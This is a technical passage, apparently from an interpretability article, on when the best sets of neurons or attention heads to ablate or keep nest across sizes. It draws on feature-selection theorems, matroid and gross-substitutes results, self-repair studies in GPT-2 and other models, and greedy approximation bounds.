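Statisticians studied the same difficulty in choosing which measurements to take. Suppose an item belongs to one of two equally likely classes, and we rank sets of measurements by how often the best possible guess from their results is right. Cover (1974), in *The Best Two Independent Measurements Are Not the Two Best*, collected three examples in which the measurements are independent within each class. In Elashoff's example, the best single measurement works better with the third best than with the second best. In Toussaint's, the two best measurements form the worst pair, and the second and third best form the best pair. Cover's own example shows that running the worse of two measurements twice can beat both running the better one twice and running each once.

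For example, suppose measurement E gives the right answer 85% of the time for either class. Measurement F is never positive for the first class and is positive for 60% of items in the second.

| Measurements | Error rate |
|---|---|
| E | 15% |
| F | 20% |
| E twice | 15% |
| E and F | 10.5% |
| F twice | 8% |

A second run of E doesn't help, because two results that disagree cancel out. A second run of F detects 60% of the second-class items that the first run missed, so the share missed falls from 40% to 16%. Since half of all items are in that class, the error falls from 20% to 8%. E is the best single measurement but is not in the best pair. The results are independent within each class, so overlap from correlated noise can't explain this.

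Cover and Van Campenhout proved that every ranking of measurement subsets consistent with monotonicity can occur. Their theorem allows the measurements to be correlated. The task is to decide whether n measurements come from the normal distribution N(μ, K), with mean vector μ and covariance matrix K, or from N(−μ, K). For any ordering of all 2ⁿ subsets that places each set before its own smaller subsets, there are a μ and a K for which the error rate rises from each set to the next.

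Peña and Nilsson, in *On the Complexity of Discrete Feature Selection for Optimal Classification*, proved the corresponding result for measurements that each have a finite number of possible values. That number can be anything from two upwards and can differ between measurements. An example shows how their proof works. Suppose that 20% of machines are faulty, and that three alarms, P, Q and R, never sound on a working machine. The best guess is "faulty" if any alarm sounds and "working" otherwise, so a set of alarms gives the wrong answer exactly when a machine is faulty and every alarm in the set stays silent. The set's error is the probability that this happens.

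| Alarms silent on a faulty machine | Share of all machines |
|---|---|
| none | 5% |
| only P | 1% |
| only Q | 3% |
| only R | 5% |
| P and Q | 3% |
| P and R | 2% |
| Q and R | 1% |

Used alone, alarm P fails to sound when it should on 1% + 3% + 2% = 6% of all machines, Q on 7% and R on 8%. Q and R both fail on 1%, P and R on 2%, and P and Q on 3%. So P is the best single alarm, but {Q, R} is the best pair, and P and Q, the two best single alarms, form the worst pair.

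The general proof fills in such a table row by row. The error of a set S is the sum of the shares in the rows for S and all larger sets that contain it. Peña and Nilsson go through the subsets in the desired order, from lowest error to highest. When they reach S, they have already filled in the rows for all these larger sets, so they can make the row for S large enough to raise its error above that of the previous set. Finally, they rescale all the rows so that the probabilities add up correctly.

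A search that skips even one set of size k can therefore fail, because that set is the best under some distribution. Peña and Nilsson show that the shortfall can be arbitrarily large. The theorems establish which orderings are possible but not how often the orderings that cause such failures occur, so we can't use them to determine what happens in a particular network or dataset.

Peña and Nilsson also found that identifying the smallest set of features with the same error as the full set is much easier than identifying the best set of a fixed size k. They assume that every combination of feature values has a positive probability and that no combination leaves two classes tied for most likely. The smallest set is then unique, and can be found by dropping each feature alone from the full set and keeping exactly those whose removal raises the error. This test works because the assumptions rule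 out perfect substitutes. If one feature were an exact copy of another, dropping either alone would not change the error, and the test would discard both even when the task needed one of them.

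## When the best sets must nest

Several conditions limit the interactions between components enough that the best sets must nest. Below, f is the set function to maximise, which is c in the damage task and −c in the pruning task.

### Additivity

The strictest condition is that c is additive, meaning that components don't interact and a set's value is the sum of its members' scores. The score prefix is then a best k-set at every size k. In any other k-set, swapping a member outside the prefix for a prefix component that the set lacks can't lower the sum, and repeating such swaps turns the set into the prefix.

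If ablation effects are additive, a single ranking also works for all three tasks. The first k components are the best k to ablate to cause the most damage and the best k to keep, and the last k are the best k to prune.

Sorting can work even when c is not additive. Suppose the damage equals the sum of the scores until it reaches a cap, because the model's predictions can only get so bad. A set with a higher sum still does at least as much damage as a set with a lower one, so the score prefix remains a best k-set. Adding or subtracting the same amount of damage for every set of size k doesn't change this either.

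### Additive scores under a matroid constraint

Sometimes only certain sets are allowed. Suppose a researcher wants the k heads with the highest total score, but at most one head from each layer. Layer 1 has heads with scores 9 and 8, layer 2 has heads with scores 5 and 3, and layer 3 has one head with score 4. Greedy search goes down the ranking and skips any head from a layer it has already used, so it picks the heads with scores 9, 5 and 4. These picks give the best allowed set at each size, with totals of 9, 14 and 18.

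Greedy search succeeds here because the allowed sets form a matroid: every subset of an allowed set is allowed, and whenever one allowed set is smaller than another, some member of the larger set can be added to the smaller one to give another allowed set. With one head per layer, the larger set uses more layers, so it has a head from a layer that the smaller set doesn't use, and that head can be added.

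*Matroids and the Greedy Algorithm* (Edmonds, 1971) compares the greedy set with other allowed sets member by member, and the lecture notes *Matroid optimization* (2015) use the same comparison to cover every size k. If another allowed k-set had a higher total score than the greedy k-set, then with both sorted from highest score to lowest, its member at some position p would score more than the greedy set's p-th member. The other set's first p members and the greedy set's first p−1 members are both allowed sets, so one of those p members can be added to those p−1 to form an allowed set. That member scores more than the greedy set's p-th member, so greedy search would have chosen it earlier. This is a contradiction, so no other allowed k-set has a higher total.

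Some reasonable rules don't give a matroid. Suppose the components to keep must fit into two megabytes. D takes up two megabytes and scores 3, while E and F take up one each and score 2 each. The best single component is D, but the best allowed pair is {E, F} because neither E nor F fits alongside D, so the best sets don't nest. Schrijver, in *The greedy algorithm and the independent set polytope*, credits Rado (1957) with proving that greedy search finds a set of maximum total score in every matroid, and Gale (1968) and Edmonds with the converse, of which this example is the smallest case. If every subset of an allowed set is allowed but the allowed sets don't form a matroid, then greedy search fails for some choice of scores.

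### Gross substitutes

A weaker condition, called gross substitutes, lets components interact, but only as substitutes of a particular kind. The economists Kelso and Crawford introduced it to study firms hiring workers. A buyer's valuation satisfies it if raising some prices never makes the buyer drop goods whose prices stayed the same. Paes Leme's *Gross Substitutability* explains that several fields discovered the same class of functions independently. Mathematicians call these functions M♮-concave (read "M-natural-concave") and define them by trades between two sets. For any sets X and Y and any component i in X but not in Y, it must be possible to either move i from X to Y or swap it for some component in Y but not in X, without lowering f(X) + f(Y).

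Additive scores under a matroid constraint meet this definition. Trading elements between two sets doesn't change their total score, and the matroid constraint ensures that some such trade leaves both sets allowed.

The property that matters for nesting concerns sets of different sizes. If X is smaller than Y, some component j that is in Y but not in X satisfies

f(X) + f(Y) ≤ f(X + j) + f(Y − j),

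where X + j is X with j added and Y − j is Y with j removed. Murota (2022), in *Discrete Convex Analysis*, lists this among the consequences of the definition. Now let X be a best k-set and Y a best (k+1)-set. Y − j has k members, so f(Y − j) is at most f(X). The inequality then requires f(X + j) to be at least f(Y), which makes X + j a best (k+1)-set. Similarly, f(X + j) is at most f(Y), so Y − j is a best k-set.

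Murota and Shioura, in *M-Convex Function on Generalized Polymatroid*, prove both directions, stated for minimisation. In their version, taking any best k-set and adding the component that helps most gives a best (k+1)-set. This is stronger than nesting, because every best k-set belongs to a chain. Greedy search can therefore break ties in any way and still find a best set at every size.

They also show that the best value never rises by more at one step than at the step before. So if the best damage rises more from pairs to triples than from single components to pairs, c can't have the gross substitutes property. But c can pass this check even when the best sets don't nest, as in the three-component table, where the best damage rises by 6, 3 and 3.

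The property also covers only one task at a time. If both c and −c have it, then c is both submodular and supermodular, so it must be additive.

### Why submodularity is not enough

Every function with the gross substitutes property is submodular, but the coverage example is submodular and its best sets don't nest. The missing requirement is easy to check for three components. Add the value of each one to the value of the other two as a pair. In a function with the gross substitutes property, the largest of the three sums must occur at least twice. For the seeds A, B and C, the sums are:

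| Single seed | Other two | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| A: 4 | B, C: 6 | 10 |
| B: 3 | A, C: 5 | 8 |
| C: 3 | A, B: 5 | 8 |

The largest sum occurs only once, so the test fails. A function has the gross substitutes property exactly when it is submodular and every three components pass this test, whatever other components are already in the set. Paes Leme attributes this result to Reijnierse, Gellekom and Potters.

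The test can also be stated in terms of overlap, the amount by which a pair's value falls short of the sum of its members' values. Among any three components, the smallest pairwise overlap must occur at least twice. So if A overlaps with both B and C, then B and C must also overlap with each other. The example fails because A overlaps with B and C by 2 each, but B and C don't overlap. Any component that duplicates part of the work of two otherwise unrelated components breaks the rule in the same way.

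The condition is hard to use on networks for two reasons. First, it requires two overlaps in every group of three to be exactly equal, and separately measured losses will almost never be exactly equal. Second, averaging can break it. *No-Regret M♮-Concave Function Maximization* (2024) notes that a sum of M♮-concave functions need not be M♮-concave, and the coverage example is such a sum. Whether person 1 is reached depends only on whether the set contains A or B, and this yes-or-no function has the gross substitutes property. So do the functions for the other five people, but the sum of all six does not. Since c is an average over inputs, it could meet the condition on every input and still fail it on the whole dataset.

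Dress and Terhalle (1995), in *Well-layered maps*, studied a broader class of functions. They call a function well-layered if greedy search is optimal at every size and remains optimal after we add any fixed amount to each component's value. The amounts can differ between components, and a negative amount acts as a penalty for keeping that component. According to Paes Leme, a function has the gross substitutes property exactly when it is both well-layered and submodular.

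The best sets can nest even when components reinforce each other. For example, let the value of a set be the sum of its components' scores plus 1 for every pair it contains. A component adds more to a larger set, so the function is supermodular. But all sets of size k receive the same bonus, so the best one consists of the k components with the highest scores. Submodularity is therefore not necessary for nesting, and it is not sufficient either.

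### The score-gap condition

A condition for measured networks must allow for small, irregular interactions. Suppose that for every set S of size k, c(S) differs from the sum of its members' scores by at most e. If the scores at ranks k and k+1 differ by more than 2e, the k neurons or features with the highest scores are the only best set of size k.

To prove this, we compare the prefix P with any other k-set T. T replaces at least one member of P with a component ranked below k, so its total score is lower than P's by at least the gap, which is more than 2e. Interactions can lower P's damage by at most e and raise T's by at most e, so c(P) is still greater than c(T).

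Suppose V, W, X, Y and Z have measured scores of 12, 9, 5, 4 and 0.5, and e is 1.5 for sets of two, three or four components. For single components, e is zero because the scores are the measured values of c.

| k | Score prefix | Gap between ranks k and k+1 | 2e | Is the prefix certain to be best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | V | 3 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | V, W | 4 | 3 | yes |
| 3 | V, W, X | 1 | 3 | no |
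| 4 | V, W, X, Y | 3.5 | 3 | yes |

At size 3, the prefix {V, W, X} has a total score of 26, so its damage is at least 24.5. {V, W, Y} has a total of 25 and could do up to 26.5 damage, so it might beat the prefix. Every other triple has a total of at most 21.5 and can do at most 23 damage. The best triple is therefore {V, W, X} or {V, W, Y}. Both contain {V, W} and lie inside {V, W, X, Y}, so the best sets nest at every size, even if the prefix isn't the best triple.

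The factor of 2 can't be smaller. If the gap is less than 2e, interactions could lower the prefix by e and raise its closest rival by e, which would put the rival ahead.

If all sets of size k fall short of their total scores by a similar amount, we can reduce e by subtracting a constant from every total before measuring the differences, since the constant cancels when we compare two sets. In the three-component table, the pairs fall short by 4, 2 and 0, so subtracting 2 reduces e from 4 to 2. The condition still fails because the gap between ranks 2 and 3 is only 1. The scores also don't have to come from ablating each component individually. The proof works for any set of numbers, including gradient estimates or scores fitted to a sample of joint ablations, as long as e measures how far their sums are from c. With such scores, e may not be zero at size 1.

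Measuring every k-set would give e exactly, but it would also reveal the best k-set and make the condition unnecessary. A random sample of sets can suggest a value for e but can't rule out a larger error in a set outside the sample. If components interact only in pairs, and no pair's interaction is larger than 0.1, then e is at most 0.1 times the number of pairs in the set, which is 0.1 for two components, 1 for five and 4.5 for ten. With this bound, meeting the condition at size 10 would require a gap of more than 9. The true e could be much smaller, because interactions of opposite signs would partly cancel. Only measurement can show how close language models come to additivity.

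### Many close scores

The score-gap condition fails for most set sizes when many components have similar scores. The gaps between neighbouring ranks add up to the difference between the highest and lowest scores, so only a few can be large. Suppose a model has 1,024 heads with scores between 0 and 1, and e is 0.01 at every size. At most 49 of the 1,023 possible cutoffs can have a gap above 0.02, and the other 974 or more have no guarantee. If a few heads have much higher scores and the rest are close together, the guaranteed cutoffs will be near the top of the ranking.

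A smaller gap still limits how much a best k-set can differ from the prefix. If the gap is g, replacing m members of the prefix lowers the total score by at least m × g, and interactions can make up for at most 2e of that loss. A best k-set therefore differs from the prefix in at most 2e/g members. With e at 0.01, a gap of 0.005 allows at most four replacements, but a gap of 0.001 allows 20, enough to replace the entire top 20. Even if the two sets share no members, ablating the prefix does at most 2e less damage than ablating the best set.

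### Nesting without these conditions

Each of these conditions is sufficient for nesting, but none is necessary. Suppose that c({X, Z}) in the three-component table were 9.5 instead of 8. The best sets for damage would then be {X}, {X, Z} and {X, Y, Z}, which nest. But c would not be additive, and the score prefix {X, Y} would still be the least damaging pair. Adding each component's value to the value of the other two as a pair would give 15, 14.5 and 11. The largest sum would occur only once, so c would be neither well-layered nor a gross substitutes function.

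The theorems on matroids and well-layered functions have converses, but these concern every possible choice of scores or costs. In the modified table, subtracting a cost of 0.75 from every set that contains X would break the nesting. X would still be the best single component, at 5.25, but {Y, Z} would score 9 and {X, Z} only 8.75. This failure doesn't matter to a researcher who only wants to rank components by damage, because they have no such cost to subtract.

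*Nested Optimal Policies for Set Functions with Applications to Scheduling* (Assad, 1985) describes another class of set functions that have a nested sequence of best k-sets, and uses it to show that greedy search is optimal for two machine scheduling problems.

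## Redundancy and synergy inside networks

Even with only three neurons, the best sets can fail to nest. This can happen because two neurons duplicate each other's work (redundancy) or because neither works without the other (synergy). Redundancy and synergy can cause failures in opposite tasks, and trained networks contain both.

### Two networks of three neurons

In both of the following networks, neurons a, b and c each output 1 in the intact run. Ablation sets a neuron's output to 0, and the damage is the fall in the final output y. In the first network, a and b are redundant:

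y = min(1, a + b) + 0.5c

Either a or b is enough to bring the first term to its maximum of 1, so having both adds nothing. A network can compute this minimum with ReLUs, units that output max(0, x), because min(1, x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) whenever x is not negative. In the second network, a and b are synergistic:

y = ReLU(a + b − 1) + 0.5c

Here the first term is 1 if a and b are both present and 0 otherwise. Both networks output 1.5 when intact.

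| Set | Redundancy: y if only this set is kept | Redundancy: damage from ablating it | Synergy: y if only this set is kept | Synergy: damage from ablating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a, b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a, c | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| b, c | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| a, b, c | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

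In the redundant network, the most damaging sets to ablate don't nest. Ablating a or b alone does nothing, so the most damaging single neuron is c, with a damage of 0.5, but the most damaging pair is {a, b}, with a damage of 1. Ranking neurons by their individual damage and ablating the top two removes c and either a or b, which does half as much damage as ablating the best pair. Gradients give the same ranking, because min(1, a + b) is flat around a + b = 2. The best sets to keep do nest, since {a} is a best single neuron to keep and {a, c} is a best pair.

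In the synergistic network, by contrast, the best sets to keep do not nest. The best single neuron to keep is c, because a and b are useless alone, but the best pair is {a, b}. The best sets to remove do nest, for example {a} ⊂ {a, c}. Removing a, b and c individually lowers the output by 1, 1 and 0.5. These drops add up to 2.5, although the intact output is only 1.5, because the term that needs both a and b is counted twice.

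The best sets to prune are the complements of the best sets to keep, so they are also nested in the redundant network but not in the synergistic one.

### Why damage and retention trade places

The table has the same two columns of numbers for both networks, in opposite order. What a set contributes when kept in one network equals the damage from ablating it in the other. This reflects a general duality. Let N be the set of all neurons and v(S) the output when only S is kept. The damage from ablating S is

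d(S) = v(N) − v(N∖S),

written d here because c is a neuron. If v is submodular, then d is supermodular. To prove this, add one more neuron i to the ablated set S. The damage grows by

d(S + i) − d(S) = v(N∖S) − v(N∖(S + i)),

which is the amount that i was adding to the other neurons still in place. As S grows, fewer neurons remain, and under a submodular v, i adds at least as much to a smaller set as to a larger one. Each further ablation of i therefore does at least as much damage when S is larger, which makes d supermodular. If v is supermodular, the inequality points the other way and d is submodular. Applying the same formula to d gives back v, because v(∅) = 0, so both implications also hold in reverse.

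The duality describes how effects combine, but it doesn't determine which task has nested best sets. The seeds in the coverage example are also redundant, but their best sets for retention don't nest, because A is the best single seed but isn't in the best pair. The best sets for damage do nest. Removing A loses no one, removing B or C loses one person, and removing either of the most damaging pairs, {A, B} or {A, C}, loses three. Retention nests in the redundant network because v has the gross substitutes property, which guarantees nesting for retention and which the coverage function lacks. Redundancy can therefore prevent nesting in either task, depending on which components overlap.

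### Backup heads in GPT-2

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), an early study of language model circuits, found evidence of redundancy between attention heads. It examined how GPT-2 small picks the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. The gap between the logits of the two names averaged 3.56. Three heads, called name movers, attended to the correct name and copied it to the output. Ablating all three at once, by replacing their outputs with averages from sentences with three unrelated names, shrank the gap by only 5%.

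They then repeated their search on the damaged model and found other heads writing the correct name. They kept the eight with the largest effects and called them backup name movers. Four of these had already behaved much like name movers in the intact model, while the others had attended to both names or to the wrong one. Two further heads normally made the correct name less likely. After the ablation, one had a weaker effect and the other made the correct name more likely.

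The MLPs showed a similar pattern. The model still performed the task well after ablating any one MLP other than the first, but ablating all of them together left it unable to do the task. Scores from single ablations would therefore make each of these MLPs look dispensable.

The same model also has heads that depend on each other. The name movers attend to the correct name because four earlier heads steer their attention away from the repeated one. Keeping a name mover without these four heads, or the four without a head that copies a name, would do little to help the model produce the correct name. This is the same kind of synergy as in the second toy network, and it makes testing heads one at a time a poor guide to which group to keep.

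Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this interaction in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. On their prompts, the gap was 2.57 in the intact model, and removing the three name movers lowered it by 0.28. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. The backups' direct contribution to the gap rose from 0.57 to 1.68 when the name movers were removed. To check that this rise mattered, the researchers removed the name movers but held the backups' outputs at their values from the intact run, and the gap fell by a further 0.57.

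They also tested whether importance scores can find the eight backups among the 141 heads that aren't name movers. They measured the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for a useless score. Ablating each head alone in the intact model gave 0.603, and the best gradient-based score from the intact model gave 0.665. Their own method ablates each head twice, with the name movers present and with them removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows, which gave 0.941. A gradient method that made the same comparison gave 0.938, so most of the improvement came from measuring in both conditions.

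The redundant toy network shows why the second condition matters. Ablating a has no effect while b is present, but lowers y by 1 once b is gone. A fourth neuron that never affected y would score zero in the intact model, the same as a. Gong and colleagues prove that any score based only on a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

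Their method requires a researcher to choose which set to remove first. A greedy search for the most damaging removals also measures joint effects, but it can expose the backups only after it has picked the name movers, which score low on their own because the backups compensate for their removal. Neither method is guaranteed to find the most damaging set.

### The Hydra effect and later studies of self-repair

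Wang and colleagues suspected that backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays, and ablated each layer's attention or MLP output by resampling it from 15 other prompts.

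"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" compares two numbers for every layer. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the predicted token. The total effect is how much that logit falls when the layer is ablated and everything downstream is allowed to change. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. This was unexpected, because an ablation can also disrupt later layers, which should make the total effect at least as large. After an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more, which the paper calls the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top token, also lowered it less. For ablations at middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

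Researchers use the term self-repair both for backups and for MLPs that cancel part of an earlier output, but the two affect rankings differently. Removing a backup along with the original does more damage than removing the original alone, but this need not be true of an MLP that cancels part of the original's output. Suppose P adds 1 to a logit, E reads P's output and subtracts 0.7, and Q independently adds 0.4. With all three intact, the total is 0.7.

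| Ablated | Remaining logit | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Q | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| E | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| P, E | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| P, Q | 0 | 0.7 |
| Q, E | 1 | −0.3 |

P and E interact strongly, because ablating both does 0.3 damage while their single scores add up to −0.4. But ablating E as well as P does no more harm than ablating P alone, and the best sets for damage nest, as {Q} ⊂ {P, Q}. The single scores still don't identify the best component to keep alone. Q scores higher than P, but keeping only P gives an output of 1, while keeping only Q gives 0.4. The example is linear, and the interaction arises only because E takes P's output as input, so even a linear network can have non-additive ablation effects.

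*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studies single heads on general text, where earlier work had studied whole layers on narrow tasks. It defines self-repair as the part of an ablated head's direct effect that doesn't appear as a drop in the final logit. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Rushing and Nanda tested models from several families, including Pythia-1B on one million tokens, and found self-repair for many heads in later layers. It rarely restored the full effect, and for a single head it varied widely from token to token, sometimes exceeding the original effect.

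Part of the compensation for an ablated head came from a small number of neurons. For one head in Llama-7B, the most helpful neuron in the last MLP made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. The most helpful neurons differed between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens. A pair of components may therefore interact strongly on some inputs but show little interaction in the average used to rank them.

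Compensation is also heavy when researchers remove many heads together. In GPT-2 XL, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compared the output after zero ablation with a baseline that subtracts only the removed heads' original contributions. With ten heads ablated, the output was 0.97 logits above this baseline, and 0.51 of that came from the remaining components contributing more to the answer.

Outside the GPT-2 name task, it is harder to predict which components will compensate. Gong and colleagues ran 12 further tests on heads with four different roles, comparing the heads' scores with their measured contributions to the repair. The two rankings agreed in the right direction in 11 tests, but the average agreement was only 0.12. None of these studies searched for the best sets at successive sizes. They show that trained models contain interactions that can break nesting, but not how often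 those interactions change which set is best.

### Cumulative ablation in image classifiers

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, trained small, fully connected image classifiers, ranked the neurons, and set them to zero cumulatively in order of rank. They chose cumulative ablation because removing one neuron from such a network often has a negligible effect. One of their ranking measures was mutual information, which is how much a neuron's output helps to predict an image's class.

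The researchers' clearest case of redundancy was the fourth hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The layer had 500 neurons, and 100 of the most informative ones were enough for full performance. Yet the researchers had to remove about 250 before the network could no longer classify images. If the neurons' contributions were additive, the other 400 would together contribute nothing, and removing the 100 would destroy performance.

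The third hidden layer of the same network behaved differently. About 70 of its 250 neurons were active. Ablating all the others had a negligible effect, while ablating these 70 left the network unable to classify. The active group was therefore both sufficient and necessary, with no sign of backups outside it. This suggests that redundancy can vary a great deal between neighbouring layers. The results are averages over 35 networks with different random starting weights, so they are unlikely to be due to one unusual training run.

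In the first hidden layer, removing neurons in order of rank had nearly the same effect as removing them at random. Amjad and colleagues suspect synergy, because these neurons' outputs varied a lot between images but each gave little information about the class by itself. This evidence is weaker than the fourth-layer result, because a similar result could appear if the neurons were about equally important or if the measures ranked them badly.

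Dependence between layers caused a clearer failure when neurons were ranked by mutual information. In a classifier of handwritten digits trained with dropout, the neurons with the lowest mutual information were almost all in the first layer. Ablating them first did much more harm than ablating neurons at random, because the second layer builds its more specific features from theirs. When the researchers ranked each layer separately, neurons with high mutual information tended to matter more. They concluded that neurons from different layers should not be ranked together by these scores.

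Amjad and colleagues also describe two cases in which any score for individual neurons can be misleading. In the first, two neurons always have the same output and each has high mutual information with the class, so both rank highly, although either could replace the other. In the second, the class depends on whether exactly one of two neurons is on, but each neuron alone has zero mutual information with the class.

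Ablation scores make the opposite errors. The two identical neurons can both score low, as a and b do in the redundant toy network. In the second case, ablating either neuron removes all the information the pair had about the class, so both score high. Switching to another kind of score therefore changes which interactions a ranking misses, but the ranking still misses some.

### Whether ablation creates the interactions

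Ablation may create combinations of activations that no real input could produce. Rushing and Nanda warn that a model never learned to handle such combinations, so some apparent self-repair may be a side effect of the ablation. Interactions that break nesting could also be side effects.

The redundant toy network shows how this might happen. Suppose a and b vary between inputs but never fall below 0.5, so min(1, a + b) is always 1 in ordinary runs. Zeroing both neurons lowers it to 0, and {a, b} can be the most damaging pair. Replacing both with their means or with values from other inputs leaves it at 1 and does no damage. The most damaging pairs then include c, and the most damaging sets nest. Nesting does fail for the set function defined by zero ablation, but that function depends on activations the network never produces.

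In real models, one such side effect comes from LayerNorm, a step that rescales each vector to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the final vector shorter, so LayerNorm scales up what is left. Let S be the scaling factor that LayerNorm divides by in the intact run, S′ the factor after ablation, and ΔDE the change in the head's direct effect. If nothing else responds, Rushing and Nanda show that

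change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

Suppose the original logit is 15, a head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02. Rescaling adds 0.30 to the logit and removing the head subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's effect without any backup. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M mattered most, the ratio was above 1 in 91% of cases under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

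LayerNorm's rescaling can't explain the backup name movers. Gong and colleagues repeated their test with the scaling fixed at its values from the intact run. The backups kept about 80% of the growth in their effects, while the growth in other heads mostly disappeared, and the score for finding backups rose from 0.941 to 0.983. They also tested whether any equally strong disturbance would expose the same heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in output. Removing these sets gave an average score of 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

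Compensation also appears after milder interventions. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* reduced the precision of important heads' weights in Pythia-410M to four bits instead of removing the heads. The heads stayed active, but the output was again well above the level expected if no other component had responded. The researchers deliberately chose poor settings for the reduced precision, so the disturbance was still artificial.

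*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the updates that adjacent layers make to the same token's vector, using about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the second update partly cancelled the first in ordinary runs, without any ablation. Scaling the first layer's update up or down changed the cancellation roughly in proportion, so the second layer was responding to the first. The cancellation was absent early in training and appeared later, which suggests that models learn it. GPT-2 didn't show it, so its backup heads must have another explanation.

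Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested the objection more directly by changing activations gradually. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and in each found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They then moved these neurons' activations in steps from their normal values to the values they take on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and measured the contributions of 81 later components.

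If compensation were an emergency response, a later component should stay at its usual level until the signal was nearly gone and then switch on. Instead, for 68 of the 81, the contribution changed roughly in a straight line from the start:

contribution = baseline + γ × dose,

where a dose of 1 is the normal activation, 0 is the midpoint between the two statements and −1 is the activation from the opposite statement. For 52 components γ was negative, so they were already opposing the main neurons in the intact model, and weakening those neurons weakened the opposition. The lines also predicted contributions at doses that the researchers had left out of the fit. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task followed the same rule, all with negative γ.

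These interactions occur within the normal range of activations, so extreme ablations didn't create them. However, the main study covers only one true-or-false task, and the researchers selected later components whose weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth. The proportion that followed the rule may differ for other components or tasks.

The dose scale also shows when the objection is strongest. If a component's activations on the two statements are x and x′, replacing x with r gives a dose of (x + x′ − 2r)/(x′ − x). Component A in the background example outputs 9 on one input and 11 on the other, so zeroing it gives a dose of 10 or −10, far outside the range from −1 to 1 in which Ahmad and colleagues found the straight-line rule to hold. Component B outputs −3 and 3, so zeroing it gives a dose of 0. Zero ablation is therefore an extreme change for A, though a moderate one for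 B, and an interaction that appears when A is zeroed may not occur in ordinary runs.

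## How much a single ordering loses

If the best sets don't nest, every ranking misses the best set at some size, but the loss may be small. Ablating the best pair could do ten times as much damage as ablating the ranking's first two components, or only 0.1% more. For a researcher who wants to report a single ranking, the size of this loss matters more than whether the best sets nest.

### The price of a single ordering

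Let f be the set function to maximise, S_k the first k components of an ordering, and OPT(k) the value of the best k-set. The price of the ordering is the largest value of

OPT(k) / f(S_k)

over all sizes k. For quantities to minimise, such as distance, the fraction is the other way up. A price of 1 means that the ordering is optimal at every size, which is possible only if the best sets nest.

In the three-component table, the most damaging pair is Y and Z, which does 9 damage. Removing the first two components in the score ranking X, Y, Z does 7, so the ratio of the most damage possible to the ranking's damage is 9/7, or about 1.29. The first two in the greedy sequence X, Z, Y do 8, a ratio of 1.125. An ordering that starts with Y and then Z matches the best pair, but Y alone does 5 damage and X alone does 6, so its ratio at size 1 is 1.2. Every ordering of these components has a ratio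 of at least 1.125 at some size.

The best ordering sometimes accepts a small loss at one size to avoid a larger one at another. On the road with towns at kilometres 0, 1, 5, 9 and 10, a planner who builds at 5 first has a total distance of 10 with two facilities, about 1.67 times the minimum of 6. Building at 1 first gives 22 instead of 18 with one facility, but the plan can then be optimal at every later size, so its total is at most about 1.22 times the minimum.

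How much a single ordering loses depends on whether we count people reached or people missed, but whether the best sets are nested does not. In the coverage example, seed A reaches four people, A and B reach five, and B and C reach all six. Measured by people reached, the ordering A, B, C is at worst a factor of 6/5 from the best set of the same size. Measured by people missed, the factor is infinite, because A and B miss one person and B and C miss nobody. The ordering B, C, A has a larger factor for people reached (4/3) and a smaller one for people missed (3/2). A guarantee about how much performance a kept set recovers therefore doesn't limit the ratio of the remaining losses.

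### The greedy bound

If f is monotone and submodular and the empty set has value zero, then for every k, the best set of size k has at most e/(e−1), or about 1.582, times the value of the first k elements in the greedy sequence. Bienkowski and colleagues credit this result to Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher.

To prove it, fix a size k and let the gap be OPT(k) minus the value of the current greedy set. Adding all k members of the best k-set to the greedy set would close the gap, because the result would contain the best set and f is monotone. Because f is submodular, the gains from adding each member separately sum to at least the gain from adding them all together, so at least one member would close at least 1/k of the gap. Greedy search picks the component with the largest gain, so each step leaves at most (1 − 1/k) of the previous gap.

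The gap starts at OPT(k), so after k steps it is at most

(1 − 1/k)^k × OPT(k) ≤ OPT(k)/e.

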